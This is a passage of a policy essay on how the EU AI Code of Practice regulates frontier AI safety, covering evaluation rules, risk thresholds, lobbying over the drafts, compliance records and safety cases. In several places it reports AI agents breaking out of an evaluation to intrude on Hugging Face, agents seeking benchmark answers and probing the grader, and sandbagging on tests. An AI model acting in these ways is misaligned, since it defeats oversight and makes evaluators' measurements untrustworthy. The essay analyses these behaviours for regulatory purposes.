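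Samwald and colleagues try to prevent this by setting rules for how signatories test. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the people likely to misuse it could, and give the model the tools it is expected to have in use. They must have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A limit on test scores would mean very little without process rules like these.

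Thorough testing can be dangerous too. Agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's July evaluations, which the company ran with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do.

A model may also detect a test and behave differently. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming on it, which researchers call sandbagging. This resembles the Volkswagen case, except that Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to detect tests. A model could acquire the same behaviour in training without anyone intending it, so banning companies from cheating would not be enough.

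Models can also cheat to raise their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking benchmark behind the July breach, and some agents looked for the answers elsewhere and reasoned about how the grading program worked. If this had raised their scores, the scores would have been a poor measure of whether they could do the assigned tasks, although the agents showed considerable hacking ability in the process.

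Even an honest, well-run test may not predict how a model behaves in real use. The Code requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A signatory can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, but this does not show how much the differences matter.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biological tests of eight AI developers. The most common were publicly described benchmarks, all of which had quickly become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. Some benchmarks aimed to measure practical laboratory skills, but nearly all missed many complexities of real work. A model that answers every question about a procedure correctly may still be unable to guide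 a novice through weeks of failed experiments. If lawmakers had set a limit on one of these scores, models might well have exceeded it without anyone knowing how much more dangerous they had become.

### Comparing biological risk across providers

A regulator that wants to hold several providers to the same outcome also needs results it can compare. In October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, found that biological-risk evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

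The baseline matters because these evaluations often try to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone. Suppose one provider reports that novices complete twice as many tasks with its model as with a search engine. Another reports that its model matches experts at diagnosing failed experiments. Even if both results are accurate, the AI Office could not tell from them which model poses the greater risk.

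GovAI also notes that evaluations mostly cover ordinary public release. They less consistently cover settings such as trusted access programmes, which give selected users special access to a model and may materially change the risk. GovAI adds that the AI Office has little insight into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings before and after release.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five. Providers should

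- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well their safeguards work and how well they resist misuse;
- specify which response follows when a model reaches each capability threshold;
- report uplift in a standardised format.

Some of the nine would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. A standard format is probably the most useful of GovAI's five priorities for an outcome-based regulator. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used a similar reporting standard, STREAM, to compare what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed about their chemical and biological tests. But none of the five priorities sets a level of uplift that a model must stay below. They would give the AI Office better evidence,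 mostly by requiring providers to take particular steps.

### What regulators can measure now

Testers can find out whether a particular safeguard works without measuring the probability of a catastrophe, because some of the events that safeguards deal with are common and others can be staged. At least three results are measurable today: the share of harmful requests that a safeguard blocks, the time a company takes to detect an intrusion, and the time it takes to install a security fix.

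An outside tester could measure the share of harmful requests a safeguard blocks by using a secret, regularly replaced set of them, including known methods of getting round safeguards. The tester would also have to measure how many legitimate requests the safeguard blocks, or a company could get a perfect score by refusing everything. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, says there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Regulators would therefore have to agree on a test before setting a limit. They would also need more statistics than the rule of three to compare two companies' safeguards.

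False alarms are a particular problem for monitoring systems. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, it will catch 99 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms will be genuine. cep raises this issue for oversight that relies on reading models' reasoning. Investigators who already know that something went wrong can find signs of it, but this does not show that a monitor could pick out the same signs among millions of ordinary records.

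A regulator could measure detection time by having testers stage intrusions without warning the security team. The rule would need a careful definition of detection. In the OpenAI case, 54 days passed between the first unintended internet access on 26 May and the alert on 19 July that led the company to start stopping the evaluations. But a team had noticed some of the activity within days, so the company could also claim to have detected it in May. Measuring the time until the company stops an intrusion would avoid this ambiguity. Staged intrusions are expensive, however, and a few successes prove little. If a company catches all ten, it could still be missing up to about 26% of intrusions like them, with 95% confidence. (The shortcut 3/*n* is slightly too high for so few trials.)

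Patching time is easier to measure. A fix has a publication date, and the company's systems can record when each machine received it. The Code recommends "regular software updates and patch management" but sets no deadline, so a regulator could add one for critical fixes. This would encourage companies to fix known flaws quickly, but it would do little against previously unknown flaws, like some of those the agents exploited in July.

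All these figures measure how well safeguards perform, and their link to catastrophe is uncertain. A company could improve them without much reducing the risk of a disaster, just as an offshore rig operator could reduce everyday injuries without making a major accident much less likely. But fast detection and patching are useful anyway, and a company that cannot manage them gives little reason to trust its claims about rarer dangers.

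### Which objectives suit outcome tests

An outcome test suits an objective when the relevant events are common or easy to stage, the result appears quickly, and an outsider can repeat the measurement. By this standard, the objectives of an AI safety code differ widely:

| Objective | Possible outcome test | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Block known types of harmful request | Share blocked from a secret test set, with the share of legitimate requests refused | Good |
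| Fix known security flaws | Time from the release of a fix to its installation | Good |
| Stop intruders | Time from a staged intrusion to its end | Good, but costly to repeat |
| Keep a model inside its test environment | Share of staged escape attempts that fail | Partial, because testers cannot try unknown routes |
| Limit help with biological weapons | Uplift over an agreed baseline | Weak until providers use comparable methods |
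| Prevent loss of human control | No direct test of the outcome | Poor |

For the last two objectives, Coglianese and Lazer's approach favours management-based rules, because the outcome is costly to measure and the technology is changing quickly. Providers would still run tests and use the results as evidence in their risk analysis, but a good score alone would not prove compliance. Containment needs both types of rule. A regulator can require a test environment to withstand every staged escape attempt, but it should also require the company to stop an evaluation when a model gets out, even if no one has been harmed.

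## Do existing AI safety codes regulate process or outcome?

The EU Code mostly regulates process. Its central duties are management-based, meaning that a signatory must identify the systemic risks of its own models, decide how much risk to accept and stay within that limit. The Code also has an outcome rule, which bars a signatory from releasing a model until it has judged the risks acceptable, but the signatory writes its own test of acceptability. The Seoul commitments and the laws of three US states follow much the same pattern.

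### The ten commitments of the EU Code

The Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues has ten commitments, each with more detailed measures under it. Most commitments combine several types of rule, so the table gives only the main type for each.

| Commitment | Key words | Main type |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" | Management-based duty |
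| 2. Risk identification | "a structured process to identify the systemic risks" | Management-based duty |
| 3. Risk analysis | "analysing each identified systemic risk" | Management-based duty |
| 4. Risk acceptance | "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" | Management-based duty |
| 5. Safety mitigations | "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" | Outcome |
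| 6. Security mitigations | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Outcome, with listed steps |
| 7. Model Reports | "reporting to the AI Office information about their model" | Prescribed step |
| 8. Responsibility for risk | "defining clear responsibilities" | Management-based duty |
| 9. Serious incidents | "keeping track of, documenting, and reporting" | Prescribed step |
| 10. Documentation | "documenting the implementation of this Chapter" | Prescribed step |

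Some of the management-based duties contain prescribed steps. Under Commitment 3, for example, providers mostly design their own analysis, but after release they must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model. Commitment 8 lets a provider decide how to divide responsibility for risk, but it also describes one arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient. In this arrangement, the senior manager who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Providers can adopt it or argue that their own arrangement is sufficient.

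Commitment 5 leaves the choice of safeguards almost entirely to the provider. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but the Code mentions particular methods, such as filtering the training data or limiting access to vetted users, only as examples. A provider that skips some of these methods has not departed from the Code, so it does not have to justify a substitution. It must still explain why the safeguards it chose are sufficient.

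Commitment 6 is stricter. Each provider sets a Security Goal specifying the attackers it must be able to withstand, which have to include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes these outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Withstanding such an attack is probably the most exact outcome in the chapter, and the drafters set it themselves. They also listed security measures for reaching the goal, but a provider may use others that achieve the same objectives.

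### One risk through the cycle

Suppose a provider is preparing to release a model that might help people build biological weapons. The Code takes this risk through four stages.

To identify systemic risks, every provider that signs the Code must examine four that it names, even if the provider considers them irrelevant: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. It then develops scenarios, such as one in which someone with basic laboratory training uses the model to solve problems that would otherwise have stopped them.

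**Analysis.** The provider gathers background evidence from research papers, forecasts and expert interviews. It tests the model, works out how each scenario could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. Papadatos, in a commentary for AI Frontiers, considers this a major advance because companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the risk itself. The estimates still can't be checked, but the AI Office can question the reasoning behind them.

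**Acceptance.** The provider compares its findings with the risk tiers defined in its Framework. In this example, a model reaches tier 1 if it can explain published biology, tier 2 if it gives novices substantial practical help, and tier 3 if it gives such help to trained biologists. The provider has decided to release tier 2 models only with strong safeguards and not to release tier 3 models. Its tests place the new model just below tier 2, but the testers may have missed some of the model's abilities. The provider therefore applies a safety margin and treats it as a tier 2 model, so the risk is unacceptable without strong safeguards.

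**Mitigation.** The provider blocks dangerous requests and restricts the model's most advanced biological functions to vetted researchers. It must then repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance stages with these safeguards in place. If it now finds the risk acceptable, it can release the model.

After release, the provider monitors how people use the model, runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, and reopens the assessment if something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk.

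For most of this cycle, an inspector would check whether the provider wrote scenarios, ran good tests and repeated the assessment. The level of risk matters directly only when the provider decides whether to proceed.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Measure 4.1 governs how providers set their limits. For each of the four named risks, a provider must define tiers that

- refer to the model's capabilities, with other measures such as risk estimates as optional additions;
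- are measurable;
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must always justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability of harm or maximum test score, and providers set their own safety margins.

Measure 4.2 then makes the provider's criteria binding. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and must also add safeguards and reassess the risks.

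Measure 4.2 depends on whether the provider has "determined" that a risk is acceptable, not on the true level of risk. A provider that analyses a risk carefully, judges it acceptable and turns out to be wrong has still complied. To show a breach of the Code, the AI Office would have to criticise how the provider reached its judgment. It might argue that the tiers were inappropriate, the tests were out of date or the safety margin was too small. Commitment 5 relies on the same determination under Commitment 4, although its requirement that safeguards "ensure" acceptable risk sounds more demanding.

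Providers have to plan ahead because they must include a tier that their models have not yet reached. In its Framework, a provider must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. It must complete the Framework at least two weeks before release. But providers may update their Frameworks if they record how and why. A provider whose model is about to cross a tier could therefore redraw the tier, if it can defend the change to the AI Office.

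### How the standard changes over time

The Code's requirements can become stricter without anyone amending them, because three terms in its glossary depend on current knowledge:

- "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.
- "Best practice" means the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as the best "at any given point in time".
- "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

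For example, Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art. Suppose that when a provider signs the Code, the best available test of biological risk is a set of difficult questions. Two years later, researchers develop a reliable and affordable way to measure how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. The wording has not changed, but if the provider still relies only on the questions, it may now be in breach.

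The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for evaluating, modelling and estimating risks. Safety mitigations need only be "appropriate", although an earlier draft required them to be state of the art too. The difference may be small in practice because, according to a recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

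Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* objects that a standard of "appropriate" gives the regulator too much power and leaves AI companies uncertain about what they will have to do. In their statement on the final text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who drafted the chapter called for continuing guidance from the AI Office and regular updates, perhaps every two years.

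### The dispute over numerical targets

The drafters had earlier tried to make the Code more exact. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which appeared on 19 December 2024 according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, proposed key performance indicators (KPIs) for many of its measures. The drafters described these as preliminary. They included the following targets:

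- 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier should be state of the art.
- For the highest risk tiers, engineers should spend 75% as many hours drawing out a model's abilities for evaluations as they spend on the company's largest non-safety project.
- Exploratory safety research should take up 10% of all research hours at larger companies.
- Every access point to a model's unreleased weights should have the specified security controls.

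These four numerical targets measure effort, the quality of tests and the coverage of controls rather than outcomes, so a company could meet them all and still release a dangerous model. For safety mitigations, the drafters wrote that "an outcome-based approach is likely most effective", because a fixed list of safeguards might become outdated or even counterproductive. Yet they proposed no KPI for those mitigations, which left the draft without a numerical target for the outcome its safeguards were supposed to achieve.

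*Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, an analysis by the US think tank CSIS, notes that the second draft was both more flexible and more prescriptive than the first. For example, the second draft let companies choose their mitigations but made them reassess their Frameworks every six months instead of every year. The final Code went back to yearly reassessments, or sooner if something happens that calls for one.

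Industry objected to the level of detail. In *Key opportunities for improvement*, Microsoft asked for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures". It argued that a quota of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating their tests. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent these comments to Germany's economics ministry in February 2025, according to the Bundestag's lobbying register. In *Key Considerations on the third draft*, Microsoft later asked the drafters to make external assessment optional and to drop reporting on near misses. Neither paper proposes a result that a regulator could measure in place of the steps it would remove, so "outcome-oriented" here mostly means giving companies more freedom over process.

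Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was more sympathetic to the draft. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he estimated that a large company with a mature safety programme could comply with everything except the quota of engineering hours by adding at most a programme manager, a lawyer and an engineer. A company's largest project may be its next frontier model, with dozens or hundreds of staff, so to meet the quota the company would have to nearly double its engineering workforce or drastically cut its other work. Brundage recommended scrapping the quota. CSIS, by contrast, thought that responsible companies should find the underlying commitment obvious, because safety and capability research depend on each other.

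Brundage also identified a KPI that could have made the evidence less reliable, because it required a company's assessments of its own Framework to "yield a positive result". Honest assessments often find problems, so this target would give companies a reason to overlook them. More generally, Brundage worried that inefficient paperwork would turn compliance into box-ticking and damage the reputation of safety work inside companies. One proposed remedy was for outside assessors to spend a week at a company every few months, so that a knowledgeable person's judgment could replace some of the documents.

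The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, removed all the KPIs and instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments". The drafters said the final version would not contain KPIs either. The change made the process rules less exact without turning them into outcome rules, and left the AI Office to judge companies' explanations instead of checking their percentages.

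Many civil society groups thought the drafters had conceded too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said that the third draft had "considerably diluted" the safeguards in the first. It welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to avoid external assessment. But because the draft drew largely on what companies already did or had promised, the institute expected it to make compliance easier without doing much to raise standards.

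Other critics cared more about which risks the Code covered than about how closely it prescribed the work. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter, objected that the third draft had made measures on fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material voluntary. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask the drafters to reclassify large-scale illegal discrimination as an optional risk, which the third draft did. The investigation also reports that model providers had their own workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups got one only near the end. These findings are good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence that lobbying caused any particular change, since the drafters received 336 survey responses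 on the second draft alone.

The final Code includes discrimination and abuse material among the examples that providers must draw on when they list possible risks, but not among the four risks that every provider must take through the whole cycle. A provider therefore has to consider them but can conclude that they are not systemic risks of its model.

Removing the KPIs did not satisfy industry either. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, still called the Code "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", according to Agence Europe.

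### The Seoul commitments and three state laws

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups companies' promises under three intended results, which it calls "outcomes", but the promises themselves are mostly processes. Outcome 2, for example, is that companies are "accountable for safely developing and deploying" their models. To achieve this, they promise to develop and review internal governance frameworks and to assign roles, responsibilities and resources. Outcome 3 is that their approach to safety is "appropriately transparent", which they achieve mainly by publishing information.

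The main exception closely resembles Measures 4.1 and 4.2. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The EU Code, which appeared 14 months later, added duties to make the tiers measurable and justify them to a regulator.

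Three US states now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk to include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but it sets no maximum probability for such an incident. Developers must explain how they set and assess their own thresholds. They must also follow their published frameworks or risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

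New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act on California's law and included the same duty to follow the framework. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). California and New York do not require such audits, so their officials will depend more on incident reports, whistleblowers and what developers publish.

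A duty to follow one's own framework gives a company a reason to promise little. Under California's law, a developer that follows a modest framework is less likely to be penalized than one that sometimes breaks an ambitious framework. Compliance audits would not solve this, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. The EU Code at least requires providers to justify why their criteria keep risk acceptable, which gives the AI Office grounds to challenge a weak framework even if the provider follows it.

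### Do self-set thresholds make compliance too easy?

Critics can object that a company that sets its own limits can choose ones its models will never reach. Suppose a provider defines its only unreached biological tier as a model that guides a complete novice through every stage of an attack without a single error. Because this tier is measurable and no existing model has reached it, the provider would meet two of the requirements of Measure 4.1 while accepting a very large risk.

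Competition could make the problem worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies, warns about companies judging their models' risk against what competitors have already released. If one company lowers its safeguards, many others may quickly follow, or small increases in risk may add up unnoticed. The Code's definition of best practice offers limited protection because it depends on what providers accept. "State of the art" is a safer standard in this respect because relaxing safeguards does not undo research advances.

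The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* argues for strict thresholds like those in other high-risk industries. It notes that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, only after several major dams had failed. This is a good argument for acting before a disaster, but it does not establish which thresholds a regulator should choose. Nobody has experience of AI catastrophes comparable to the long experience engineers had of dam failures.

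Defenders of self-set thresholds can reply that no regulator yet knows the right ones. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts generally agreed that thresholds should be justified but not on how, and were unsure how many tiers there should be. Governments have also had trouble setting thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed at the Seoul summit to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but the EU Code still left the choice of thresholds to providers the following year.

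The EU's experience with a fixed compute threshold supports this reply. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In their statement on the final Code, the chairs warned that this threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. Training compute is relatively easy to measure, yet a threshold based on it can go out of date within a few years, and a fixed limit on biological capability might not last any longer.

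This is a strong argument against writing exact thresholds into the Code now, but a weaker one for leaving the decision to providers, because they do not know the right thresholds either. A regulator can also reject a bad threshold without knowing the best one. The AI Office, for example, may be unable to say exactly how much help for novices is too much, but it can reject a tier that a model would reach only after becoming extremely dangerous. Because there are so few providers, it can also compare their tiers and ask the most lenient provider to explain the difference. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) already compares Measure 4.1 with the published frameworks of five developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

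The case for self-set thresholds also conflates two questions. The first is how much risk a model with certain capabilities creates, a factual question that providers are better placed to answer because they know their own models best. The second is how much risk the public should bear. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) notes that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". Providers have no special expertise on that question, and they profit from releasing models whose risks fall largely on others.

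The AI Office could therefore state roughly how much of each of the four named risks is acceptable and let providers translate this into capability tiers for their own models. This would give the Office a common standard for questioning providers' tiers, and a provider could no longer justify a lenient tier just by saying it was willing to accept the risk. Risk estimates are too unreliable, however, for the Office to use the acceptable level as a simple pass mark.

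## What records show that a company complies?

Providers set their own risk limits under the EU Code, so the AI Office can rarely check compliance by measurement and mostly has to read the provider's records. The Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires four sets of records, which a provider produces at different points in a model's life.

The Framework comes first and covers all of the provider's models. It specifies the risk tiers and safeguards, who is responsible for each part of risk management, and whether outsiders, including governments, influence release decisions. At least once a year, the provider must assess whether the Framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and record each departure and the reason for it. The Code requires the provider to send the AI Office the Framework and every update, but not this assessment, so the Office may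 have to ask for the list of departures.

The Model Report usually covers a single model. It gives the provider's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the test results that support them, and the limitations of the safeguards. It also justifies any security measures the provider used in place of the Code's. The provider must include a model specification, which describes how the model is intended to behave. The Code doesn't explain how to judge a specification, but GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* offers a rubric, with criteria such as whether the specification covers all significant intended behaviours.

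If a serious incident occurs, the first report covers the events, the harm, the model's involvement and the provider's response. A root cause analysis can follow. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, with fields that match the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Under a recital to the Code, providers should start recording relevant information before any incident, because it may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of one.

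Finally, the provider keeps records that the AI Office can ask to see. It must keep detailed technical descriptions ready and up to date. It must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk management and its reasons for relying on particular methods, but it need not compile this material until asked.

| Record | Main contents | Deadline | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (Measures 1.1 to 1.4) | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers, responsibilities, timing of lighter tests | Final version within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release; to the AI Office within five business days of approval | None stated |
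| Model Report (7.1 to 7.7) | Model description, reasons for release, risk analysis, test results, safeguards, outside reports | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; for the most capable models, an update at least every six months, with exceptions | None stated |
| Incident reports (9.2 to 9.4) | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model's role, response, root cause | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Five years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |
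| Technical file (10.1) | Detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, evaluations and safety mitigations | On request | Ten years after release |
| Decision records (10.1) | Processes, measures, key decisions, reasons for choosing particular methods | On request | None stated |

The ten-year retention period appears to cover only the technical descriptions. The decision records have no retention period of their own, although an investigator may need them years later to find out why a company released a model.

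### What each kind of record proves

Suppose a provider claims that a filter checks every request to its model for content related to biological weapons. A written policy shows that the provider intended to do this. A log shows when the filter was running and for which products. A test result shows what share of dangerous requests the filter blocked, and an outside report shows that someone other than the provider examined the filter.

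Policies are the weakest evidence, because a company can write one without changing anything else. Logs are better, and test results are usually better still. But a company with good test results still needs logs, because a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in a test gives little protection if it runs on only half of the traffic.

Outside reports are harder to rank because their value depends on what the evaluators could see. Evaluators who read only the policy can confirm only that it exists. The Code therefore requires the Model Report to describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, unless the evaluators give the AI Office this information themselves. To count as independent, evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in management.

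The records a company needs also depend on the type of rule. For a prescriptive rule, such as one that requires companies to encrypt model weights, a log is usually enough. For an outcome-based rule, the company needs a test result. Under a management-based rule, logs can show that the company followed its plan, but an inspector still has to judge the plan. A partial adopter that has replaced a recommended step has no log of that step, so it relies more on test results and outside reports.

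The Code also gives the AI Office a way to check the test scores. For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A reader might find, for example, that a software bug stopped the model halfway through a task and lowered its score. But if a bug affected 10% of the runs, the chance that five samples would include an affected run is only about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with about 96% for 30 samples. The Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any evaluation that a release decision depends on.

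### How a safety case connects the records

The AI Office could receive all these records and still not know how they show that the risk is acceptable. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The Code does not use the term, but it requires a justification in the Model Report with much the same content.

Take a hypothetical provider whose tests could not rule out that its new model would help novices build biological weapons. The provider wants to claim that members of the public cannot get substantial help of this kind through its chat service. Its argument has four steps:

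| Step | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter checks every request | Logs from every product that uses the model | A new product that bypasses the filter |
| The filter lets through at most 2% of dangerous requests | Results from a secret test set | A higher rate in a later test |
| Attackers have no wording that reliably gets past the filter | A report from outside testers who found none in 2,000 hours | Discovery of such a wording |
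| The company suspends any account after ten blocked requests | Suspension logs | A backlog that delays suspensions |

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 dangerous questions. If 2% of attempts succeed, each answer takes 50 attempts on average, so the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts, of which 980 are blocked. If each account allows ten blocked requests, the attacker would use up 98 accounts.

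Setting out the argument this way shows that nothing in it prevents one person from opening 98 accounts. A reader would probably miss this gap from the filter's test results or the suspension logs alone, since each looks satisfactory. The provider could close the gap by checking users' identities before giving them access to advanced biological functions.

The argument also depends much more on the third step than on the second. If an attacker finds a wording that nearly always works, getting answers to 20 questions will take little more than 20 attempts, and the 2% figure no longer matters. The only evidence for the third step is that some testers failed to find such a wording in a limited time. A regulator with one day to review this safety case should probably spend it on the outside testers' report.

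The company writing a safety case wants to release the model, so it may look for evidence that supports its claim and stop once the argument seems complete. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, tries to counter this. It requires a safety case before a company uses, even internally, a model that can do much of the work of AI researchers. The company must argue that the model will not sabotage it or cause an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities. Both a governance board and an outside organisation should approve the argument. For models capable of sabotage, the template also has the company try to break its own safety cases.

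### When would the justification fail?

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, an account of how the provider decided to proceed, and "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold. The conditions may be the most useful of these to a regulator. If the provider describes them clearly enough, anyone can check whether one has occurred, which isn't possible for the provider's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

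Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The first example is that one of the conditions listed in the report has come about. The provider must then repeat the full risk assessment. In effect, it has agreed before release, when it has no failure to explain away, on what would make it reconsider.

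For this to work, the conditions have to be observable. If the hypothetical provider wrote that its justification would fail "if the model's risk profile changes materially", it could dispute whether almost any event met that condition. A better condition would specify the event and the test, such as someone demonstrating a wording that gets more than half of a secret set of 200 dangerous requests past the filter. The provider should also name the person who watches for this, since it could otherwise happen unnoticed.

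Providers have a reason to write weak conditions for an update, because every clear one may create work later. The Code limits what they gain from this. The other examples it gives of grounds for an update apply even if the provider left them off its list. They include new tools for the model, changes in how people use it, serious incidents and near misses. Because the conditions must be "reasonably foreseeable", the AI Office can also ask afterwards why the provider failed to foresee an event that its own staff had discussed.

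A provider that deliberately changes its model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but if someone else discovers a way past the filter, the provider only has to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". It could keep the service running in the meantime, although a separate duty to address risks continuously may require it to act sooner. A careful provider would state next to each condition what it will do on the day the condition occurs, such as restricting the affected functions.

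### What the records look like in practice

Companies send Model Reports to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary, so the best public examples are frameworks. METR's template shows what a precise framework might contain, though METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and does not represent METR's own recommendations. OpenAI has published a summary of its actual framework.

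METR's example and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* differ most in how easily an outsider could tell whether a company had kept its commitments. In METR's example, a model reaches the risk tier for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing obstacles to larger attacks. OpenAI says it has set in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a tier, but the summary does not include those scores.

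Records of the lighter tests that providers run between full assessments can show a breach only if the provider has committed to run them at specific points. A later version of METR's template requires the company to run them at fixed points, including each doubling of effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) and before the model gets new tools. An auditor with the training logs could quickly check whether a company had done so. OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run such tests, for instance when it releases an updated model, so no log could show a breach of that commitment.

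It would be unfair to judge OpenAI's compliance from this alone, since the AI Office receives the unredacted Framework, which may be more exact. Even so, the summary reveals two apparent departures from the Code:

- The Code requires measurable tiers for all four of its named risks. OpenAI sets out none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It also says that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks.
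- The Code excuses a provider from a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. (Propensities are its behavioural tendencies, and affordances include the tools it can use.) OpenAI excuses itself if the capabilities have not "materially changed". Under this wording, a model that had become more inclined to deceive its users, but no more capable, might not need an update, unless OpenAI judged that the change had undermined its case for release.

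OpenAI's reasoning on manipulation may well be right, because influence campaigns are easier to spot in real use than in a laboratory. But the Code has no general clause that lets a signatory replace tiers with monitoring, so OpenAI seems to have adopted only part of a chapter it signed in full. The public can see this only because OpenAI disclosed its approach.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the summary in May, it said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), posted on 31 July, describes more broadly how the company has aligned itself with the Code. It lists testing before release, a network of outside testers, published reports on each major model and the two frameworks. Nearly all of this is evidence of policy. The post itself contains no test results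 or logs, but it links to model reports that contain results. It uses cybersecurity as its example of adapting governance in practice, but does not mention the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had traced to its own models less than two weeks earlier.

Anyone may copy METR's template, so a company could adopt its exact wording in an afternoon and have a more convincing Framework than OpenAI's without running any tests. The template leaves a blank for the company to explain why it chose its testing points, and a company that had only copied the text would probably struggle to fill it in.

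### Choices that the records leave out

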